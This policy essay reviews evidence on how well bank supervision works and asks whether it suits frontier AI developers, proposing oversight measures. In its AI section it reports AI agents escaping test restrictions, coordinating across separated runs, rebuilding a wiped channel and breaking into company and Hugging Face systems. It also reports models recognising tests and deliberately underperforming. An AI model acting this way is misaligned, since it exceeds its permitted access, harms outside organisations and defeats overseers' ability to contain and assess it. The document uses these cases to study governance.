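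Much now depends on whether banks take observations seriously. Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026) reports that Fed and OCC officials told banks not to ignore them. For instance, an observation about weak controls in a new lending programme could become a formal finding if the bank doesn't respond. But SVB's examiners gave non-binding advice on interest rate risk for years, and it didn't work. The Fed has also introduced monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. These could shorten the delays if senior supervisors are willing to act on them.

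The limits may matter most when a disaster is unlikely but would be enormous. A 3 percent chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $300 million, ten times that of a 60 percent chance of losing $50 million. Yet only the $50 million loss is "likely", the word the OCC and FDIC chose for enforcement against unsafe practices. Critics raised this problem, but the agencies kept the word because they thought it struck the right balance. The Fed's wording is more flexible. Its staff need enough evidence to show their estimates of probability and harm are plausible, and its vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions. At a novel firm, where nobody can estimate the chance of disaster with much confidence, examiners may need such an exception to act early.

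## How well supervision works, and what limits it

Supervisors spend much of their time on the banks that worry them, so heavily supervised banks can look worse than others even if supervision makes them safer. To measure the effect of supervision, economists look for banks that received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their own condition.

### When the supervisors quit

In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls) in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. S&Ls were lenders that mostly made home loans. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two of the 11 who kept their jobs were field supervisors. Those two had to watch almost 500 S&Ls, and supervision took about two years to return to normal.

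Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because its backers wanted better transport links and were not responding to the health of local S&Ls. In a 2018 draft, they compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered S&Ls with those in the rest of the country, which had to follow the same rules.

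After the supervisors left, the district's S&Ls put 3.5 to 5 percent more of their assets into risky property investments than S&Ls elsewhere did. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 percentage points. Their assets also grew by an extra 15 to 21 percent. The S&Ls' reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only through accounting devices. Core capital fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to other districts, at a time when the average S&L reported capital of only about 3.5 percent. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 more failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because they inferred the effect on failures from S&Ls in other districts.

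Falling oil prices might have explained some of this, but a comparison of Arkansas with Missouri, two states with little oil, showed the same pattern. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. The extra risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when the other districts promised 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six weeks.

This study comes closest of all to the problem of a novel firm, because Congress had only recently let S&Ls expand into these investments and most of their managers had little experience with them. But commercial banks had made such loans for years, and S&L regulators had already classed them as riskier than home loans. The visiting examiners in 1986 didn't know the individual S&Ls, but they presumably could recognize a bad construction loan. The supervisor of a novel firm can't get equivalent knowledge by bringing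 in examiners from another district.

### What more attention achieves

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a less extreme case than the loss of nearly all supervisors. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, whose borders date from the law that created it in 1913. A bank that is among the largest in one district would not stand out in another. The largest few banks in each district get about twice as many supervisory hours as similar banks elsewhere.

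Hirtle and her colleagues matched these top banks with similar banks in other districts, using 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks from 1991 to 2014. The top banks' share of bad loans was 15 to 25 percent lower and their earnings were about 40 percent less volatile, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns. Hirtle and her colleagues acknowledge that the top banks may also have had local advantages that the matching missed. Failures were too rare in the sample to study directly.

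Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, studied failure using the hours Federal Reserve staff spent on all US bank holding companies. They relied on three influences on those hours that have little to do with a bank's current condition: how much attention other banks in the district need, the bank's size rank there, and a timetable that lets small, healthy banks go two years between examinations. Doubling the hours lowered a bank's chance of failing or being rated 4 or 5 in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. For banks already rated 4 or 5, the chance fell by 8 points.

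Extra attention for one bank can leave less for others. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half but shifted their time towards large banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shift lowered risk at large banks but raised it by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. The shift may still have been the right choice, because a large bank's failure does more damage.

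A bank's rating can depend partly on who examines it. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared state and federal examiners, who by rule take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the same banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge.

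Granja and Leuz (2024), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied what happened after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient agency that had supervised several of the largest firms to fail in 2008. Stricter agencies took over its work in 2011, and the banks it had supervised then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent compared with other banks. The increase was concentrated in banks with plenty of capital, and the stricter supervisors may have pushed managers to assess loans better.

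*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that strictness can also reduce lending. It found that during the financial crisis, stricter supervisors made banks admit more losses and closed failing banks sooner, which lowered the cost to the deposit insurance fund. The two findings are compatible because a weak bank that has to admit its losses in a crisis has less capital to lend against, while a healthy bank after the crisis can afford to improve its lending.

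Beyhaghi and his colleagues measured what goes into a supervisor's rating, so their study can't show whether supervision makes a bank safer. They found that examiners become more lenient in good times and stricter after a crisis. Tomy (2026), discussing their paper and one by Correia and his co-authors, asked what causes so much examiner discretion and what its consequences are.

Together, these studies are good evidence that supervision makes ordinary banks safer. Many of the researchers worked at the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in the answer, but few outsiders can get the confidential data. The results are much weaker evidence about novel firms. The studies measured bad loans, volatile earnings and bank failures, all of which have long records. Correia and colleagues found that supervisors foresee most bank failures with high accuracy, but they had well over a century of earlier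 bank failures to learn from. It is also hard to infer from an average effect across many banks whether supervisors would prevent a rare disaster at one unusual firm.

### Few people want strictness in good times

In January 2006 the US bank regulators proposed guidance for banks with large concentrations of commercial property loans. Banks objected, which Tarullo says was predictable, but so did many members of Congress from both parties. At a hearing that September, the members complained that the guidance would harm economic growth. The agencies issued it in December, stressing that its thresholds were not limits.

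More than 500 banks failed in the crisis that followed, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property. In *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance* (2013), Friend, Glenos and Nichols found that 23 percent of the banks above both of the guidance's main thresholds failed between 2008 and 2011, compared with 0.5 percent of banks below both. The supervisors had correctly identified the risk about two years early but had little support for acting on it.

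Tarullo explains why support for bank supervision is rare. Most regulation has organised groups on both sides, such as employers and workers. But in good times almost everyone wants banks to lend, and insured depositors have no reason to worry. Even community groups, which usually favour regulation, recently opposed higher capital requirements for mortgages with small down payments, because poorer borrowers would have got fewer loans. After a crisis, the public blames supervisors for having allowed the lending.

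Congress gave the bank regulators some protection from this pressure by letting them fund themselves and limiting political control over them. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president needs a good reason to dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the FDIC and the OCC, while the Federal Reserve seems to be exempt. An agency head whom the president can dismiss at any time will find it harder to slow down a popular boom.

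Pressure for leniency is likely to be even stronger with a novel firm. Its investors and customers can speak for it, and officials may want to look friendly to innovation, but the people it might harm usually don't know they are at risk.

### Success is hard to see

The public rarely sees the work of bank supervisors until a bank fails. If an examiner persuades a bank to drop a dangerous practice, nobody outside hears about it, and nobody can be sure that the bank would otherwise have failed. The best-known cases are therefore nearly all failures, and decisions that were reasonable at the time tend to look foolish in hindsight.

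Supervisors also hear more complaints about being too strict than about being too lenient. A bank that finds an examiner too strict can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress, but when an examiner is too lenient, the bank may be the only one that knows. People who live near a polluted river may quickly notice that an inspector isn't doing the job, but a mistake in a bank's risk model may do no harm until property prices fall years later. Because of such delays, supervisors also get little feedback to learn from.

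### Why central control discourages judgement

Edward Kane, an economist who studied the savings and loan (S&L) crisis of the 1980s, blamed supervisors' incentives for the delay in closing insolvent S&Ls. Closing one could look like an admission that its supervisor had failed. By waiting, a supervisor might keep a good reputation and move to a better-paid job before the S&L was closed, while the losses to taxpayers grew.

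Tarullo thinks this explanation fits the heads of agencies better than ordinary examiners, many of whom may not be looking for another job and couldn't have overruled their superiors. It also doesn't explain well why supervisors are lenient with banks that seem healthy. Since the S&L crisis, the law has required an official investigation of every costly bank failure, so an examiner who worries about their reputation should want to be strict early.

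He puts more weight on pressures inside the agency. Its leaders can't watch every examiner, so they issue lists of priorities. A leader who wants strict supervision adds to the list whenever a new danger appears. Examiners concentrate on the list because skipping an item could bring a reprimand. If an examiner pursues something else, a superior may dismiss the concern, and a bank that learns of this may stop taking the examiner seriously. As the list grows, examiners also have less time for problems that aren't on it.

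Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of a later investigation outweighs these pressures. They generally told him that any one bank was unlikely to fail, while ignoring the leadership's priorities had immediate consequences. He admits that this survey was unscientific, but it plausibly explains how a capable examiner could notice something odd and leave it alone. The same pressures can also lead examiners to write up trivial faults to show that they checked an item.

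Priority lists help because leaders can see trends across many banks that an examiner at one bank would miss, and because some examiners need the direction. But a novel firm's greatest danger may not show up in any trend, so it probably won't be on the list. Setting aside hours for examiners to look for other problems would help only if managers reward that work even when examiners find nothing.

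### Signature Bank and the shortage of examiners

Examiners with good incentives still need enough time and colleagues to do the work. Signature Bank in New York grew from $43 billion in assets at the end of 2017 to $110 billion five years later. By then, crypto customers supplied about a fifth of its deposits, and about 90 percent of all its deposits were uninsured. On 10 March 2023, the day Silicon Valley Bank closed, customers withdrew about a fifth of Signature's deposits within hours. New York's regulator closed the bank two days later.

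In a review published that April, the FDIC blamed the failure mainly on poor management but also criticised its own supervision. It had been unable to staff its Signature team adequately since 2017. From 2020, an average of 40 percent of the positions for supervising large banks in its New York region were vacant or filled by temporary staff. Because of the shortages, examiners finished some reviews of the bank late, never did others, and missed critical warning signs, according to Visbanking's *Regulatory Staff Shortages Played Role in Bank Failures*. Tarullo notes that the FDIC also found the team's skills and experience inadequate for a bank changing so quickly.

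More examiners might not have saved Signature. The FDIC concluded that it could also have acted sooner on problems it already knew about, and *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found weaknesses in how both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve escalate concerns. But vacancies probably do the most harm when a bank is changing. A temporary examiner can follow the previous year's work at a stable bank, but at Signature that work would have described a smaller bank with different customers.

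The shortage has a longer history. Tarullo calculates that the average size of the five largest US banks, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between 1999 and 2024. The number of OCC examiners grew by about 27 percent over the same period, and the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a bank 10 percent larger needs about 6 percent more supervisory resources. At that rate, a bank that triples in size needs almost twice as many (3^0.6 ≈ 1.93). This is only a rough guide, because the largest banks have also become more complex.

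### The staff cuts announced in 2025

In April 2025 the FDIC told its employees that it planned to cut its workforce by about a fifth. In October the Federal Reserve announced the 30 percent cut in supervision staff that Barr opposed. It applied to the Board's supervision division in Washington, which was to shrink from almost 500 authorised positions to about 350 by the end of 2026. The figure did not include the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the system's supervisors.

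The best argument for the cuts is that the agencies have narrowed what examiners may formally criticise, which should reduce their work. But finding a serious risk takes more skill than finding a paperwork error, and Tarullo says many experienced supervisors have left. Experience is hard to replace, as the S&L regulator learned after moving to Dallas.

We can't predict the effect precisely from these studies. In the S&L case, nearly all the supervisors were lost, and Hirtle and her colleagues didn't count the hours of Board staff. Board staff help decide whether to take action against large banks, so having fewer of them could either slow those decisions or remove a layer of review. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress during and just after the 2008 crisis would have been about 10 percent lower if the Federal Reserve had already had its 2014 staff in 2007. An agency that waits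 for trouble before hiring will have to train people during a crisis.

### Capture through money and through a shared outlook

Regulatory capture is the tendency of an overseer to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. An examiner who hopes for a well-paid job at a bank may avoid upsetting it. An examiner may also spend so much time with a bank's staff that their view of the business starts to seem like common sense.

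The evidence that regulators go easy on firms to win future jobs with them is weaker than many people assume. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied bank regulators' careers and concluded that banks mostly hire regulators for their expertise, especially when enforcement becomes tougher. A regulator who wanted such a job would therefore have reason to be rigorous. Agarwal and his colleagues also found no sign that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for private-sector jobs.

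A shared outlook is harder to measure because the people affected may not notice it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the crisis. He found a culture that avoided disagreement and deferred too much to banks. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim's report relied on interviews, so it can't establish how common the problem was. But it resembles Tarullo's description of examiners who stay quiet to avoid a rebuff.

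Both kinds of capture may be worse at a novel firm. An examiner who becomes one of the few officials to understand a new business will be valuable to the handful of firms in it, and no other employer might pay as much for that knowledge. The examiner also has to learn the business largely from the firm's own staff, with no similar firms to check the staff's account against.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

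Agencies often rotate examiners so that nobody stays at one firm for too long. The S&L case suggests that newcomers can help. After supervisors from other districts arrived in 1986, enforcement actions in the district rose by 76 percent over the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. But the district had also been badly short of people, so the increase may have come partly from having more staff. Rotation also removes examiners who know the firm, and fewer people have that knowledge when the firm is novel.

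Cooling-off periods stop officials from taking certain jobs immediately after they leave their posts. Since 2005, US law has barred a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for one year after leaving the regulator. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied other federal restrictions that apply only above a certain salary. Many employees kept their pay just below that level, apparently to protect their chances of a private-sector job. Such rules clearly matter to the people they cover, but this doesn't prove that they improve supervision. A long ban could also deter the specialists most needed to supervise a novel firm.

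Peer review lets colleagues from outside a bank's supervisory team question the team's conclusions. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up a committee system for the largest and most complex banks that brings together their supervisory teams, economists and market specialists. Examiners can raise a worry there informally before taking it to the bank. Tarullo thinks the system finds new risks better than ordinary supervision does, but says its success is hard to judge. Some participants told him it had become rigid. He doubts the agencies could afford it for thousands of banks. Cost matters less with only a few novel firms, though each extra reviewer may delay action further.

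Fees from supervised firms can pay for examiners without a yearly vote in Congress, but they can also make an agency dependent on those firms. The Office of Thrift Supervision got more than a tenth of its revenue from one company, Washington Mutual, which could have switched to another regulator by changing its charter. Granja and Leuz found that supervision became stricter after the office closed, which is consistent with this problem, although the agencies that replaced it differed in other ways too. Setting the fee by law and giving the firm no choice of supervisor would be safer.

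Having two agencies supervise the same firm can help when one is too lenient. Agarwal and his colleagues' results suggest this, because federal examiners were tougher on problems that state examiners had let pass. But banks also seemed to put off fixing problems until the tougher examiners arrived. And where banks can choose their supervisor, competition between agencies may encourage leniency. Hirtle and her colleagues cite a study by Marcelo Rezende which found that banks that switched between state and national charters typically received a better rating from the new supervisor. Nor does a second supervisor always prevent failure, since Signature and Silicon Valley Bank both failed despite having state and federal supervisors.

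Some economists propose paying examiners bonuses linked to the market price of a bank's shares and debt. Tarullo objects that market prices can't reflect problems that only a supervisor could find, and that a bank may fail long after the responsible examiner has left. He sees more value in a clear process for escalating concerns, with named officials and deadlines for their decisions. This would show who had received a warning and what they did about it, though it wouldn't make a timid examiner braver.

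### Whether AI tools would help

Tarullo's preferred long-term remedy is artificial intelligence, because he thinks it could help with both the shortage of expertise and the fear of raising an unwelcome issue. Under his proposal, an agency would build its own AI model and give it confidential examination records, banks' financial data and outside analysis. The model would flag possible weaknesses, which examiners would have to investigate. The agency would then record the examiners' conclusions and whether their superiors accepted them.

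The AI model would have no career at stake. It could flag a problem missing from the priority list, which would give the examiner an official reason to investigate. A superior who dismissed the concern would know that investigators could read the decision if the bank later failed. At first, a flag would only add an item to the examiners' agenda. Tarullo would let AI drive the examination programme only after long and favourable experience with it.

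Supervisors already use some tools of this kind, such as the European Central Bank's Athena, which searches and classifies supervisory documents. This can save time, but that isn't evidence that banks have become safer.

Silicon Valley Bank shows both the appeal of Tarullo's idea and its main weakness. He points out that a model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem there and nobody followed up. A better model might have given a clearer warning, but supervisors already knew about several of the bank's problems. The record of decisions may therefore be the most valuable part of the proposal, and an agency could introduce it now without any AI.

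AI can't supply a novel firm's missing loss history. A model that looks for patterns from past bank failures may not flag a business that could fail in a new way. AI would probably be more useful for tasks that don't depend on past failures, such as comparing what a firm told its investors with what it told its supervisor, finding every change to an important assumption, or checking thousands of internal messages for engineers' unresolved objections. This might have helped a great deal at Wirecard or London Capital & Finance, where much of the evidence was scattered across documents and departments.

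The tools bring their own risks. A firm that learns what triggers a flag can write its documents to avoid one. If the firm and its supervisor use similar AI models, both may overlook the same problem. Agency leaders who want less supervision can ignore the flags or set the system to produce fewer. Examiners may also treat the flags as another checklist and stop looking for anything else.

An agency could test the idea by giving a model old examination files up to a certain date and asking it to list the most serious concerns. The test should include banks that survived, so that the agency can count false alarms. It should also avoid famous failures such as Silicon Valley Bank, because a model that has read about the collapse could appear to predict it. Experienced examiners should review the same files without knowing the outcome. The agency could then see whether the model finds dangers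 that the examiners miss, and how many hours they would spend on its false alarms.

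## Whether the comparison between banks and frontier AI developers holds

Most of the evidence about supervision comes from banks, so its value for AI depends on how closely frontier AI developers resemble banks. Wills thinks supervision suits industries where officials face great uncertainty and know less than the firms do, and argues that frontier AI is one. Other supporters add that close supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only if accidents would be very harmful and there are few firms to watch.

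These arguments rest on five premises: the firms are complex and opaque, conditions change fast, the stakes are high, there are few firms, and fixed rules would go out of date or firms would game them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* adds that supervision must be able to achieve its aim. All five premises could be true of an industry that officials still couldn't supervise well.

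### How well the premises hold

Frontier AI developers are probably more opaque than banks, because they don't fully understand their own product. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, between May and July 2026. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got past network restrictions during internal training and cybersecurity tests. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

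A bank's managers can usually find out what is in their loan files by reading them. An examiner at OpenAI in May would have seen the same puzzling traffic the engineers saw and might not have understood it either. The examiner's access would still have helped if the examiner had asked for the audit sooner.

Conditions at AI developers also change at least as fast as they do at banks. When OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using and restarted the tests, the agents built a new one within days. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of its maker's later actions, whereas a mistake inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI developers are more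 like banks than drug makers in this respect. This is a good argument for continuous oversight, but supervisors would have to act faster than bank supervisors usually have.

The evidence on stakes is less direct. According to Barr, Americans lost nearly 9 million jobs, 8 million homes to foreclosure and $17 trillion in household wealth in the 2008 financial crisis. AI has not caused anything comparable, and Wills accepts that many of its risks, especially the most serious, are still speculative. Some people in the industry are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. His estimate deserves attention because he knows the technology, but it is a personal judgement, whereas the 2008 figures describe losses that have already happened.

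Some dangers of frontier AI, such as its ability to find software flaws, are easier to demonstrate than others. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes a private meeting on 7 April 2026 at which the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of five major banks about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public after finding that it could discover hidden software flaws faster than people or any existing tool.

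There are still few frontier AI developers, with Ball and Ramakrishnan counting five to ten in the United States. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of 20 at eight AI developers would require 160 people and cost $64 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person. If each developer spent $1 billion a year on AI research, that would be less than 1 percent of their combined research spending. Officials could justify that cost without being sure that a catastrophe would occur, although recruiting 160 qualified people would be harder than funding them.

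Because there are several developers, supervisors can also begin to compare them with one another. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. LawAI, a legal research institute, reported that Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures by late August. A supervisor could have asked every developer the same question as soon as the first one reported a problem. But a US supervisor can't examine a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, one of the companies that copied OpenAI's new training approach within months.

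That training approach also shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing power to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

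Legislators could try to define training more carefully, but they would have to settle many questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan list. For example, should the total include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a failed training run? If one model discovers a better design for the next, does the next model inherit its legal status? LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem of a legal proxy that stops working as its drafters intended.

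Reporting rules can miss cases too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software library RubyGems, possibly in part because the scope of that duty is unclear. In these examples, the rules missed cases by accident. There is much stronger evidence of deliberate gaming by banks, such as their use of credit lines of just under a year, than by AI developers, though developers would have a similar incentive.

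The premises mostly hold, though the one about the stakes is the least certain. They give governments a reason to want something like supervision, but they don't show that a bank supervisor's tools would work on an AI developer.

### No agreed proxy measure

Bank supervisors can start from a capital ratio, even if they don't trust it completely, but no comparable number exists for an AI developer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes three scores and would require stronger safeguards as they got worse.

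Mehta's "effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions. The formula multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. Suppose a model scores 100 for computing power and 0.9 for autonomy. In a sealed test environment its reach might be 0.02, giving an estimate of 1.8 (100 × 0.9 × 0.02). If the model escapes and its reach rises to 0.5, the estimate rises to 45, or 25 times as much.

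The low score therefore depends on the seal holding, which is what a supervisor most needs to check. Mehta partly allows for this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculating the score whenever their reach changes. But the score can be recalculated only once someone notices the change, and at OpenAI no one did until July.

Another of Mehta's measures counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access. Mehta provisionally gives full weight to hours with access to the model's internals and a weight of 0.2 to hours in which the tester can only send it questions, so 1,000 hours of questions alone count as 200 at most. This would discourage a firm from hiring outsiders and then showing them very little. However, the score measures effort rather than safety, so a model could score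 highly even if thorough testing showed it was dangerous.

The third measure is a score for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta cites evidence that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, so their results may not show how they would behave outside the test.

Better research may improve all three measures, but none of them can absorb losses as capital does. If regulators underestimate the risk of a mortgage, the bank's capital still covers some of the loss, whereas testing that misses a problem covers none of the resulting damage, however long the testing takes.

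### Harm to outsiders

A bank usually does its worst damage by failing. Its owners lose money first, which gives them some reason to be careful, and supervisors can look for trouble in its accounts. An AI developer can harm outsiders while solvent and profitable. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't depend on any weakness in OpenAI's finances, so a rating based on earnings and capital would not have predicted it. The new US test for a formal finding, which mostly leaves out harm to outsiders, would probably have missed it too.

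The comparison works better for a model that much of the economy relies on. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people and organisations, in which a single successful attack could make countless other systems malfunction. This would resemble the failure of a large bank, and some of the same precautions would help, such as plans for keeping essential services running. A supervisor who looked only for such failures could miss a model that works as it should but helps someone build a weapon.

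### Damage that nobody can contain or undo

When Silvergate closed, it stopped taking risks and repaid its depositors. Deposit insurance would have protected many of them if the bank had run out of money. Closing an AI developer might achieve much less. If someone has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the copies will survive the company. Creditors may also want to sell the weights, which are valuable, perhaps after the security staff have left. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for overseeing developers, gives the difficulty of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading as one of the main reasons that frontier models need special treatment.

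Supervisors also have to act earlier when harm can't be reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand. Starting with a mild step is reasonable when a bank can still fix the problem, but a supervisor of AI developers may get only one chance to intervene and may have to use it while the evidence is weak.

Governments also tolerate some bank failures and learn from them. If one AI disaster would be intolerable, supervisors have to learn from near misses instead, such as the escape at OpenAI. But near misses are an uncertain guide. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned that stopping that incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

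### Danger before release

Officials often check a product just before a firm sells it, but frontier AI can be dangerous earlier because developers use their most capable models internally before customers get them. Mehta considers internal use one of the least governed parts of the industry. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development but leaves most purely internal tools outside any formal regime.

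A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, write its security software or train the next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model with hidden harmful tendencies could pass them on to a model it helps train. A law that required approval only for public releases would not have applied to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, because Anthropic chose not to release it publicly.

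This difference strengthens the case for supervision. An internal model has no customers to complain about it, and journalists may not know it exists. Wills argues that supervisors with access to the firm could learn of new capabilities before the public does and monitor how developers use their own tools. But a licence condition that covers only new products would be too narrow. The supervisor would also need notice before a developer gives a powerful model more autonomy or access inside the company.

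### Who decides how much risk to accept

Even a supervisor who understood the technology perfectly would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bank supervisors can now base much of that decision on capital and liquidity rules, but no detailed rules set an acceptable level of risk for AI. An official who delayed a model would therefore be deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research.

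That is a lot of power to give an unelected official. Bank examiners had similar power before capital ratios became binding, and Tarullo doubts that their agencies worked out the best overall level of risk. The examiners' work was also hard to judge. When a bank failed in the 1960s, its supervisors might have missed the danger, seen it but lacked a suitable remedy, or reasonably accepted that a few banks would fail. Outsiders could have the same difficulty judging supervisors' work after an AI accident.

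The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because the first AI supervisors would lack two advantages that bank examiners had. By the 1960s, federal examiners had about a century of experience with bad loans, and deposit insurance limited the damage when they were wrong.

Supporters of supervision can reply that someone has to learn what good rules would look like. Tarullo similarly proposes that supervisors watch a new bank product before regulators set limits for it. The OCC is taking a similar approach to banks' own use of AI. Its new framework for examiners adds no requirements for banks, and the agency expects to update it as supervisors learn more, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). But those examiners can rely on established expectations about banks' models and operations, which an AI supervisor could use only in part.

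Learning also doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the rules. The United States adopted a binding capital ratio 122 years after federal bank supervision began. Rules can also come first. US nuclear regulation started with concrete rules written by in-house experts, and regulators later moved towards broader principles.

The reply therefore justifies giving supervisors wide discretion for a limited time, but not leaving the basic choice to them permanently. Legislators can't specify the right test for a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can say which harms matter most and how strong the evidence must be before an official may delay a model. They could also require supervisors to publish their reasons, with secrets removed, and make the broadest powers expire unless the legislature renews them. An AI supervisor would still have to make difficult judgements, but would be applying elected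 politicians' choice.

### Rival and complementary approaches

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on whom the law should cover. Their sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or planned to in the current one. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than the technical details of its models, and small firms would be exempt. The duties could then apply to the whole company, including its internal security. Wills's example of a trigger is training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. This has the same weaknesses as SB 1047, so a spending test would probably be better.

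A large developer could try to split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to deal with such tricks, and that they would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. If cheaper models become dangerous too, they think the leading developers would still need special oversight, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They also leave open what covered firms should have to do, with options ranging from basic disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

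*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that those duties start as broad principles, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, with regulators and independent experts closely checking how developers comply. The rules would become more specific as good practice emerged. Some could be specific from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report, but rules on preventing misuse should stay flexible because the techniques are changing.

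This approach fits well with supervision, but it assumes, among other things, that regulators can judge whether a firm's safety practices are good enough even if they can't write detailed rules. That is plausible, since it's often easier to find a flaw in an argument than to make a better one. But a regulator that knows too little can still miss the flaw, as happened with Boeing's flight control software. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators seek help from outside experts and urgently build up their own staff. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if effective safety measures already existed, if people outside the companies could develop them equally well, or if legal certainty were a key aim.

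A government could instead rely on transparency alone. *Radical Optionality* recommends starting with reporting duties and information-gathering powers, without creating significant barriers to innovation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with disclosures that companies can make on their own. Each company would publish who can stop a dangerous decision, when that arrangement took effect, some measurable results, and whether anyone has tested the power to stop. Contracts and laws would follow.

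Transparency requires few resources and gives officials little power to abuse. It may be enough if public criticism makes firms behave better. But developers can't safely publish everything a supervisor would want to see, and readers can't stop a project that worries them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This would provide much of the access that supervision needs but none of the authority, so the evaluators couldn't stop a project either.

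Liability lets courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. Officials then don't have to predict which precautions will work, and the firm has a reason to use what it knows to prevent harm. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $1 billion, because they can lose only the company's $100 billion. They would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though society would gain if they did. Liability is more useful for smaller harms that a court can trace to one developer.

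Finance offers another model, in which an industry body writes and enforces rules under a government agency. An article in Lawfare discusses such a body for AI, with a nonprofit board that the president could not dismiss. A plan from Treasury secretary Scott Bessent reportedly names the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, as the agency in charge. The Commission has long overseen industry bodies but lacks the expertise to judge whether an AI model could help with cyberattacks. An industry body could pay its staff more than the government does, but its members would have an interest in keeping the rules weak.

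### What critics fear

The arbitrary decisions that Wills warns about could be political. An administration might threaten to delay a model because it disliked the company's politics, and the public might never find out, since most supervision is confidential. Governments also buy from and depend on these companies, which could instead make officials too lenient. Rotating supervisors and reviewing their decisions would help with both problems, but the fear of political misuse is a good reason to let firms appeal quickly to someone outside the agency.

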